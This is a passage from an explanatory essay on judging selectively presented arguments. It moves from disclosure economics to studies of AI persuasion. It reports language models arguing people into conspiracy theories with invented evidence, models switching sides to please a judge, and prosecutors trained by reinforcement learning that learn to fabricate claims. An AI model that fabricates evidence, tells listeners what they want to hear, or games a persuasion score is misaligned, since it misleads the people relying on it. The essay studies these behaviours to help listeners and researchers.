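A listener could therefore rationally move away from a claim after hearing decent arguments for it. It is less clear whether people often do. Gwern's notes, which carry the confidence label "unlikely", report that a 2017 replication of one of the best-known backfire studies did not find the effect. There is better evidence that people reason about what a speaker left out. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) tested whether listeners lower their belief in a conclusion after a biased speaker gives them weak evidence for it. The effect depended on what participants expected of speakers, and it was absent among the 238 participants (a third of the sample) who did not expect speakers to lead with their strongest evidence.

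### How scepticism can force out the whole truth

An advocate who knows how the listener reasons may change what he shows her. Economists have studied cases where each side anticipates the other, and under some conditions the listener learns everything the advocate knows.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples who may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. If he labels a box "at least six apples", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with his label, he does best to state the true number. The argument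 holds even for a monopolist who will never see his customers again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. In every reasonable outcome of his model, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. In the example of the ten signs, a sceptical listener counts every sign she hasn't seen as unfavourable. Each favourable sign the advocate holds back then divides her odds by 1.5 / (2/3), or 2.25, so he shows them all. Her scepticism makes him follow the third rule, and she learns exactly how many of the ten signs are favourable.

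This result holds only if the buyer can take in everything the salesman could show. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of observations, fewer than the salesman has. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. She still learns quite a lot if the observations differ in quality by small degrees. But if each is simply favourable or unfavourable, and she has time for three of ten, the second rule applies again, with a ratio of 1.19.

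### When the listener does not know what the source holds

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's, the buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption Milgrom called extreme. He suggested dropping this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but did not work out what would follow.

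Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the business. One explanation is that shareholders cannot be sure the managers have any information to release. Suppose half of all boxes hold a diamond, and the advocate has a 50% chance of learning what is in his box and getting proof. He shows the proof if there is a diamond and otherwise says nothing. He is then silent about half of the boxes with diamonds and all of the empty ones, so silence has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers the listener's estimate that there is a diamond from 50% to 33%. If he always knew the contents, his silence would lower it to zero. An advocate who knows his box is empty therefore benefits from the listener's uncertainty, because she cannot tell him from one who learned nothing. *Persuasion under Second-Order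 Uncertainty* describes a seller in much the same position, who keeps quiet about bad test results because product tests are occasionally inconclusive.

A source that can keep trying until it gets a result it likes creates a related problem. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models an expert who runs one public test and may then run more in private, revealing only the results that suit him. Drug companies are in this position when they publish a registered trial and carry out others later. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra tests, the expert can prove he is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and revealing all the results. If the audience is unsure of the maximum, he may be unable to prove this. When the uncertainty is large enough and he would gain from picking among further results, he does worse in every equilibrium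 than if he could commit to stopping after the public test. An honest expert therefore also has reason to want a visible limit on his own attempts.

### When the listener can verify nothing

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic theories of direct communication into two families. In one, the source may withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, known as *cheap talk*, the source can say anything without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982) started much of the work on cheap talk with *Strategic Information Transmission*. They showed that in equilibrium a better-informed source in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. They also found that, in one sense, communication is more informative when the source and the listener want more similar things.

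Suppose the quality of a product is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points above the truth. He cannot credibly report the exact quality, because if she believed his reports he would add 10 to each, and she would soon start subtracting 10. At most, he can credibly tell her whether the quality is below or above 30. She then estimates 15 if he says "below" and 65 if he says "above". A seller whose product is exactly 30 would like her to think 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so he is indifferent between the two messages. With a worse product he prefers "below", and with a better one he prefers "above", so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted her estimate to be 25 or more points too high, he could tell her nothing informative. Nor could a paid advocate who wants her belief to be as high as possible whatever the truth,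 because he would always send the most flattering message she was willing to believe.

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) showed that the published proof that such equilibria exist contained incorrect statements. It gave a counterexample and a correct proof. The theorem was true, but its faulty proof had gone unrefuted for almost forty years in one of the most closely read papers in economics.

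### A limit on reasoning about selection

All these models assume a listener who can work out what a source's choice of statements implies. Abram Demski, who studies the mathematics of rational agents, argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that no computer program can do this in every case, even when the source follows a rule simple enough for the listener to predict the next statement.

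A source might announce the theorems of arithmetic one by one, following a fixed rule. A listener who knows the rule can run it herself to see what comes next. If she is also certain that the source is honest, she must treat every statement it will ever announce as true, and every statement whose negation it will ever announce as false. To have consistent beliefs now, she would need a way to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, but logicians have proved that no program can do that for all statements of arithmetic. The difficulty remains if she gives this rule only some probability, because she still has to say what she would believe if the source were following it.

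Demski shows that no computer program can take every computable source seriously, trust what each one announces and keep its beliefs consistent. Ordinary cases can still be tractable, as the ten signs took only a few lines of arithmetic. The result does not justify taking filtered statements at face value, since a listener who does so still gets the wrong answer in the cases she could have worked out. It mainly counts against the hope that one method will correct for any source's selection. In practice, listeners have to settle for a short list of plausible rules, as the listener did when she averaged two.

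### Which of these conditions an AI conversation meets

A person who pastes a tenancy agreement into a chatbot and asks for every clause that favours the landlord is in a fairly similar position to Grossman's buyer. He can check each quotation in seconds, and he knows the model was given the same text. If the list is short, he has some reason to think that such clauses are few. His inference is weaker than the buyer's, because the model may have overlooked some clauses.

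Most requests for an argument are different. If the person asks whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, the model may draw on a vast amount of text that he has never seen. He can't tell whether it left out a study because the study was inconvenient or because the model had no record of it, which is the uncertainty in Dye's explanation. Claims that he can't check are closer to cheap talk, and a model with an assigned side resembles the paid advocate, whose unverifiable statements carry no information. If someone else sends him the argument, he also doesn't know how many drafts the sender generated before choosing this one.

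Grossman's seller adds detail because silence costs him money. That pressure is also weak for a chatbot, which usually gives three reasons when asked for three, however suspicious the reader is. The three signs under the second rule are a good model of such an answer, because three respectable reasons exist for almost any position that people dispute.

Unlike the buyer of apples, the user can change the request. He can ask for every consideration rather than three, ask for those on the other side, or open a new conversation and ask the question without hinting at an answer. Asking for every consideration moves the model towards the third rule, under which a short list would be revealing. But he cannot confirm that the model has complied, and it can keep producing weak points for as long as he asks, so the list may never run out.

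## Whether AI systems argue as well for false conclusions as for true ones

When a user tells a language model which side to argue, the side factor is 1, and the model's case is evidence only if the case factor differs from 1. That depends on the model's *truth advantage*, the extent to which it persuades better when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Researchers can measure this by assigning sides at random on questions whose answers they know, then comparing how far listeners move toward true and false answers. Several groups have run similar experiments and reported truth advantages ranging from none to moderate.

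### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues asked American participants to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They analysed only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, which left out committed believers and sceptics. Each participant then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Afterwards the participant rated the theory again.

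The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been almost entirely trained away. The model's instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The second experiment used the standard model with nearly the same instructions, and the third used it with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
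|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two experiments, the model raised people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, and the difference was small enough to be chance. OpenAI's safeguards had no detectable effect. The results varied by topic. In the first experiment, conversations about the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised belief by 19 points when the model argued for the conspiracy theory and lowered it by 26 when it argued against. For COVID-19, the figures were 20.5 and 17.5. But only 43 people discussed the attacks and 101 discussed COVID-19, so these differences between topics may not be reliable.

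The researchers then told everyone who had heard a case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and had the model rebut its earlier false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. Karpathy had a similar experience when one model persuaded him of a view and then of its opposite. His case shows the effect of argument more clearly, because nobody had told him that the first argument was deceptive.

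### What the averages leave out

The case factor can differ from 1 even when the average effects are equal. Suppose a source moves every listener by 12 points when its conclusion is false. When its conclusion is true, it moves 30% of them by 40 points and the rest not at all. The average is 12 points either way, but a listener who moved by 40 points could be certain that the conclusion was true. The likelihood ratio depends on how often a particular reaction occurs when the conclusion is true and when it is false, which can't be determined from the averages alone.

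In the first experiment, though, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of participants when the model argued against a theory, but in only 8% when it argued for one. Suppose that all the theories were false, and that a participant knows only that the model argued for a randomly chosen side and moved her belief by at least 40 points. The likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2, so the probability that the model was on the true side rises from 50% to 67%. If it moved her belief by less than that, as it did for most people, the ratio is 84/92, or 0.91, and the probability falls to 48%.

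Less dramatic thresholds are even less informative. Costello and colleagues ran a statistical test on the two sets of reactions, and its result implies that the shares of people passing any given threshold differed by at most 11 percentage points. If half of the people argued into a theory passed some threshold, at most 61% of those argued out of one did, a ratio of at most about 1.2.

The ratio of 2 may also be too high. The researchers examined the large shifts only after seeing the data, and the rating scale left more room for belief to fall than to rise. The average starting belief was about 55, so more people probably started above 60, where a rise of 40 points was impossible, than below 40, where a fall of 40 was impossible.

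A more basic problem with reading any of these figures as a case factor is that the true conclusion in this experiment was nearly always that a conspiracy theory was wrong. To measure the case factor for arguments in favour of a conspiracy, the researchers would have needed a good number of real conspiracies, which they acknowledge exist. Without them, nobody can separate the effect of arguing for the truth from the effect of arguing against a conspiracy.

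### When the false side seems stronger

Participants in the first experiment also rated the strength of the AI's arguments from 1 to 5. Those who heard a case for a conspiracy theory gave an average of 4.11, and those who heard a case against one gave 3.84. The standard model produced a similar gap in the second experiment.

The gap in the first experiment was about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, about 57% of the cases for a theory and 43% of the cases against one would score above the midpoint between the two averages. If a participant knew nothing else and began with a 50% probability that the AI's conclusion was true, giving its arguments a score above that midpoint would lower her probability to 43%.

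This result does not justify a general rule that strong-seeming arguments are suspect. People had chosen theories they found partly plausible, so an AI arguing against the theory was challenging them, and they rated it as more adversarial. They also said that the AI arguing for the theory gave them more new information. Conspiracy theories, like tales of forgery, also have the advantage of a motive and a villain. Arguments for real conspiracies might get the same high ratings.

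The ratings show that how strong an argument seems can be a poor guide when a listener compares opposite sides. They did not track persuasion very well either, since the cases that people rated higher did not change their beliefs significantly more. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and rose more among people whom the AI had just argued into a conspiracy theory.

### Telling the model to be truthful

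In the third experiment, telling the model to be truthful did give the true side an advantage. The model was about as good as before at arguing people out of conspiracy theories but much worse at arguing people into them, partly because it would not argue for the theory in some conversations. When Costello and colleagues compared only theories for which the model would argue either side, it was still 3.2 points less persuasive on the false side (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), so the remaining advantage could be substantial or close to nothing.

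The model still raised belief in the theories by 4.8 points on average, although an automated fact-check rated its claims about equally accurate whether it argued for the theories or against them. The researchers think it did this by picking out suggestive facts and omitting their context. The instruction to be truthful is also of limited use to someone who receives an argument from somebody else, because she can't see whether the prompt included it.

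Two further studies give conflicting hints about why AI systems might argue better for true conclusions than for false ones. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI conversations still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. If persuasion works through evidence, it should usually be easier to persuade people of true conclusions, which tend to have more evidence behind them.

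But *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that a model could also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about events that had only just happened, such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, before there was much evidence against the theories. When more was known about the gunman, as after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, the model relied heavily on those facts. A model that can persuade people of the truth when there is little evidence for it can probably persuade them of some falsehoods too.

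### A quiz with known answers

A quiz avoids some of the problems with conspiracy theories, because right and wrong answers can be about the same sorts of things. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The quiz had ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two answers to choose from. Some people took it alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

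Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were arguing for. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They were not allowed to search the web.

| Persuader | Quiz takers who agreed when the persuader argued for the right answer | Quiz takers who agreed when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
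|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |

The last row comes from the people who took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of the answers right. It shows how often they would have agreed with a partner who was assigned a side but said nothing. They would learn nothing from that partner's side, yet their agreement would have a ratio of 2.4 because they knew some of the answers.

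Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders by about 3 percentage points when arguing for right answers and about 10 when arguing for wrong ones. The same thing happened at the museum, where most of the brilliant arguer's extra successes were on genuine maps. Human persuaders already convinced most people of the right answers, so a more skilled persuader had more people left to win over on the wrong ones. If a quiz taker ended up agreeing with Claude, the answer had a 66% chance of being right, compared with 70% if she had agreed with a silent partner. Her agreement after hearing Claude's arguments was therefore a slightly worse guide to the truth than her unaided opinion.

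This comparison is rough because the paper's accuracy figures do not quite match its agreement figures, but the accuracy figures support much the same conclusion. Quiz takers were right 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Weighted equally, those rates average about 69%, compared with 70.2% for people working alone. The average with human persuaders was also 70.2%.

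Claude's failures to persuade were more informative than its successes. Quiz takers rejected 11.4% of the right answers it argued for and 54.3% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.21. An answer they rejected after hearing Claude defend it therefore had a 17% chance of being right.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions. They compared DeepSeek with the earlier human persuaders on the question types that both experiments used. The model was again more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, and agreement with it was again weaker evidence that the answer was right. The likelihood ratio of agreement was about 2.6 for DeepSeek and 3.2 for the humans. This comparison is less reliable than the earlier one because people were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

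Quiz takers' agreement with Claude's wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. If the fall was steady and agreement with right answers stayed flat, the ratio of agreement with right answers to agreement with wrong ones rose from about 1.7 on the first question to 2.3 on the last. On average, people agreed with Claude 72.6% of the time before they confidently recognised that it was arguing for a wrong answer, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. There was no comparable change with human persuaders.

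That kind of learning depends on knowing some of the answers. So does much of the apparent truth advantage in the quiz, since people who got 70% right on their own could already reject many wrong answers. In a field where they knew nothing, their agreement with a silent partner would have a ratio of 1, and any truth advantage would have to come from the persuader's arguments. Alexander was in roughly that position with ancient history, and we can't tell from the quiz what Claude's ratio would have been there.

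### Arguing against the model's own opinion

Even on questions with no agreed answer, a model might argue better for conclusions it would have reached itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its opinion. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300.

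The models then argued before a judge, a weaker model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *debate* sessions, two models defended opposite answers. In *consultancy* sessions, one model defended an answer while the judge questioned it. Each of the four models argued both for and against its own opinion, and won more often when it argued for it.

Carro and colleagues also gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's opinion and one against, without saying which was which. For all four models, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. A listener who went by clarity would therefore have leaned away from the models' own opinions. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's opinion may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, but this explanation comes from research on human lying,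 and they say it is unclear whether it applies to AI.

The judge may have caused some of the advantage. When the researchers repeated a question with different models and arguments, the judge chose the same answer about 78% of the time in consultancy and 85% in debate, so its own opinion probably decided many of the contests. Language models may often share opinions because they learn from much of the same text. If the judge tended to agree with the other models, they would win more often when defending their own opinions, even if their arguments were no better. The experiment had no human judges, who might have reacted differently.

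If models do argue better for conclusions they hold, the listener benefits only to the extent that the models' opinions are correct. Suppose a model makes a compelling case 60% of the time for conclusions it holds and 40% of the time for those it doesn't, and that its opinion is right on 80% of the questions. It would then make a compelling case 56% of the time when told to defend a true conclusion (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and 44% of the time when told to defend a false one, which gives a case factor of about 1.3. The listener would learn much more by asking the model for its opinion, if it answered honestly, because that would give a ratio of 80/20, or 4.

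However, a model does not always choose the side that matches its opinion. Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose personality clashed with the model's opinion, then let the model pick which answer to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

### More persuasive than experts

Current models are more persuasive than almost any human advocate a listener is likely to meet, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than those in the conspiracy and quiz experiments. Three of the experiments measured how far people's agreement with positions on British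 policy moved on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

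The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policy positions themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. For their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

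These results show how much skill a listener now faces, but they do not give a likelihood ratio, because policy positions have no agreed right answer and a donation is not a claim. That skill may make a case less informative, as the brilliant arguer's did, depending on how the persuader wins. A persuader who wins by finding better evidence may have a truth advantage, but one whose methods work equally well for any conclusion will not.

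Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's lead to the amount of information it could deliver. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from an average of about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

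Each of the 37 claims can be new evidence to someone who hasn't heard it. But they all come from one source arguing for one conclusion, so a listener who counts them separately will give them too much weight, as with the brilliant arguer's points. A model may therefore gain influence just by making more claims, which it can do for either side.

The evidence is mixed on whether confident wording also makes the models persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", helped to explain Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz. In the policy experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and taking them into account did not reduce its lead. An AI can sound confident and say a lot whether or not its conclusion is true.

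When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits how much a single conversation can change someone's long-term opinions, but it does not protect a person who votes, buys or signs something the same week.

Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. So even if a model made more accurate claims when arguing for the true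 side, they would give that side little advantage with listeners who judged claims only by how they sounded.

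## Claims and steps the listener can check

Listeners can check parts of a case themselves by looking up a date, repeating a calculation or opening a cited study. Such a check helps if cases for false conclusions fail it more often than cases for true ones. Listeners learn almost nothing from a check that nearly every case passes, or from a hard one that cases for true and false conclusions fail equally often.

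### Proofs that a machine can check

Suppose a source claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and points out that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding those two factors takes some work, but the listener can check them in a minute. No source, however clever, can find two such factors for a prime. So if the listener multiplies correctly and gets 8,051, the claim is true regardless of who supplied the factors or why.

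Proof assistants such as Lean do the same for much longer arguments. These programs check each step of a mathematical proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A skilled source can hide a faulty step from a human reader, but good writing has no effect on a proof assistant, which misses a faulty step only if the program itself contains an error. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty proof in Crawford and Sobel's paper.

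Suppose a source can find an acceptable proof for one in ten of the true statements in some field, and for one in a million of the false ones. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, whether the proof came from a professor, a swindler or a language model with an assigned side. A failure has a ratio of only about 0.9, because the source can't prove most true statements either. In the museum example, by contrast, the brilliant arguer's failures were more informative than his successes.

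When a program checks a proof, the listener still has to make sure that it checked the right statement. There are no even prime numbers above 2, so a source can easily prove that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, or anything else about them. The proof is correct, but someone who reads only the summary may think it shows something interesting. Also, few of the conclusions that people argue about can be stated as theorems. For example, a theorem about the effect of rent control would have to assume most of what is in dispute.

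### Questions whose answers the source cannot prepare

A listener can sometimes test a claim that he can't verify directly. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a source claims that they have different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the source can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, it has to guess, and it will be right half the time. Each correct answer is therefore twice as likely if the colours differ. Ten in a row are 1,024 times as likely, which would raise his confidence in the claim from 20% to 99.6%.

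This is a simple *interactive proof*, a procedure in which a listener with limited abilities questions a source that may be far more capable. In the usual definition, the listener accepts a true claim at least 2/3 of the time if the source defends it properly, and accepts a false claim at most 1/3 of the time, whatever the source does. A pass then has a ratio of at least (2/3) / (1/3) = 2, and a failure has a ratio of at most (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. If the listener repeats the test with new random questions, he can multiply the ratios, so five passes have a ratio of at least 32. If the rates are exactly 2/3 and 1/3 and the source passes 14 of 20 rounds, the six failures cancel six passes, and the remaining eight give a ratio of 2⁸, or 256.

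In an interactive proof, a source has at most a 1/3 chance of getting a false claim accepted, whatever it does, because success depends on random choices that it cannot foresee. The brilliant arguer's successes, by contrast, were worth little because his skill also helped him when he was wrong. A new coin toss decides each of the ten rounds, so the rounds count separately, unlike the modest arguer's ten arguments.

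Suppose a false conclusion rests on a fifty-step argument with one faulty step. A listener who carefully checks five steps chosen at random has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If arguments for true conclusions contained no faults, finding none would be only about 1.1 times (1 / 0.9) as likely when the conclusion is true as when it is false. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that anyone with a mathematical proof can rewrite it in a longer form that spreads any error over many places. A reader can then check a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols and catch a false claim at least half the time, however long the proof is. Nobody knows how to do this for an essay, so its reader should probably check the steps that seem least obvious.

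### Checking five factual claims

Many persuasive cases consist more of separate facts than of linked steps. Random checks work better on these cases, because a case for a false conclusion may contain several invented facts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an expanded account of the conspiracy experiments, compared the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims when it argued for and against a theory. An automated fact-checker with web access scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false. An average conversation contained 12 or 13 claims concrete enough to check and relevant to the theory.

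The fact-checker also judged 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true, so it is reasonable to treat arguing against a theory as arguing for the truth. The two right-hand columns below give the likelihood ratio for a listener who checks five randomly chosen claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | False claims when arguing against | Ratio if all five are accurate | Ratio if at least one is false |
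|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% | 1.1 | 0.70 |

With the standard model, all five claims would be accurate 79% of the time when it argued for the truth (0.955⁵) and 27% of the time when it argued for a falsehood (0.772⁵), a ratio of 2.9. A listener who started at 50% would move to 74% if all five claims checked out and to 22% if she found a false one. With the model instructed to be truthful, the same checks would move her only to 52% or 41%. If she checked twelve claims instead of five and all were accurate, the ratio would rise to about 13 with the standard model, but only to about 1.3 with the truthful one.

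These figures assume that each claim is true or false independently of the others in the same conversation, which is unlikely. Some theories give a model few facts to use, so its invented claims probably cluster in certain conversations. In the extreme case, every claim would be false in 22.8% of the conversations arguing for a theory and 4.5% of those arguing against one, and no claim would be false in the rest. Five accurate claims would then be no more informative than one, and the ratio would be 0.955 / 0.772, or about 1.2. The true ratio for the standard model is probably between 1.2 and 2.9.

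The calculation also assumes that the listener judges each claim as the automated fact-checker did. If she missed half of the false claims but never rejected a true one, the ratio would fall from 2.9 to about 1.6.

Checks would have caught some newer models much more often. In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told several more recent models to argue for or against a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. When the models argued for a theory, 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, as were 82.1% of Grok 4's and 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's. If the claims were independent, five random checks would have exposed at least one false claim in about 93% of Claude's conversations, and a single check would usually have been enough for the other two. But participants had no fact-checker, and these three models raised their belief in the theory by an average of 16 to 23 points.

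### Accurate claims for a false conclusion

Fact-checking catches made-up claims but usually misses true ones chosen to mislead. In their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 when the model was instructed to be truthful. These increases were close to those across all the pro-conspiracy conversations, so the model could persuade people without making many false claims.

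That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly choose which conversations would be accurate. Some theories can be supported with true but suspicious-sounding facts, so a model can argue for them both accurately and persuasively. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data, and even the most accurate quarter of conversations may have contained a few falsehoods. But the experiment with truthful instructions points to the same conclusion, because belief still rose when few of the model's claims were false.

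Suppose a source argues that a bridge collapsed because of sabotage, and points out that the chief inspector resigned a week earlier. The listener confirms the resignation, but the source has left out that the inspector had announced his retirement a year before. He was just as likely to resign whether or not someone sabotaged the bridge, so his resignation is not evidence of sabotage. To discover this, the listener would also have to look into the circumstances, which takes longer and has no obvious stopping point. *The Impact of Information Credibility on AI Persuasion* (2026) describes a medical version, in which an AI reports a lab test that supports a diagnosis and omits the patient's risk factors. Calling the laboratory would confirm the test but would not reveal that the risk factors were left out.

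This also explains why the value of checking fell so far when the model had instructions to be truthful. Passing a check is informative only if cases for false conclusions often fail, and when a source stops inventing things, those cases no longer fail much more often than cases for true ones. The listener was still better off, because the cases for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive. The prospect of being checked can help in a similar way. If a source expects to lose credibility when someone catches it in a false claim, it has a reason to leave such claims out, and it may then have few arguments left for some false conclusions.

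### Who picks the claims

Checking works only if the listener chooses which claims to check, and does so after the source has committed to them. Suppose a case contains twelve claims, four of which are invented. If the source chooses which five to document, it can pick from the eight true ones, and all five will pass. A source on the true side would pass as well, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1. The advocate at the diamond auction did much the same when he picked three favourable signs out of ten. If the listener instead picks five claims at random, they are all true only 7% of the time.

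A source that expects random checks can add harmless truths to its argument. If it adds twelve to the same case, the listener is choosing from 24 claims, four of them invented, and her five checks will all pass 36% of the time. Ordinary AI conversations already contain a lot of such padding. *Just the Facts*, a study in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, classified about a quarter of the AI's factual claims as too minimal to bear on the dispute, such as the claim that federalism divides power between national and state governments. A listener can defend herself by crossing out every claim that would be true whichever side was right, then choosing at random from the rest.

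The listener might prefer to check the claims the conclusion most depends on, since a wrong date in a minor anecdote hardly matters. This is sensible if the source doesn't expect it. But a source that knows which claims she will check can keep those accurate and invent supporting details. A reasonable compromise is to check the central claims and a few others chosen at random.

### Whether facts are what persuades

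Checking claims is more useful if claims are what persuade people, and *Just the Facts* suggests that they largely are, at least in conversations about conspiracy theories. In the ordinary version of the conversation, participants' belief in a theory fell by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In that version, the AI made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, and relied instead on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling.

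When asked why they had become less confident in their theory, people mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own reasons for believing it. Few mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise.

The researchers caution that their instruction removed several things at once, including specific facts, cited sources and precise wording, so they can't say which mattered most. The AI also argued only for the true side. But GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. These results suggest that people respond to things that look like facts, many of which can be checked.

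In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the highest-scoring kinds more common. The score depended almost entirely on how much the prosecutor raised a juror's estimate of the probability of conviction. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any claim that did not come from it as a fabrication.

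Before training, the prosecutors fabricated about one claim per trial when facing a juror who began at 10%. After 100 rounds of training, they fabricated more than six. Over the same period, the smaller model's average effect on that juror rose from 49 percentage points to 86. Fabrications were associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were some honest methods, such as appeals to logic, and the score did not distinguish fabrication from honest methods. The jurors were also language models, so the experiment does not show that people would have been equally easy to fool.

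The trained prosecutors became worse at recognising their own fabrications, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial. Yet the fabrications themselves became more obvious. Any given version of the model identified later ones more easily than earlier ones. Asking a source whether its claims are true may therefore be a poor substitute for checking them, even if the source is not trying to deceive. The best results came from combining guidance on honest persuasion with a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods. The penalty in effect made someone check the claims during training, when catching dishonesty could still change the model's behaviour.

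### Citations that few people open

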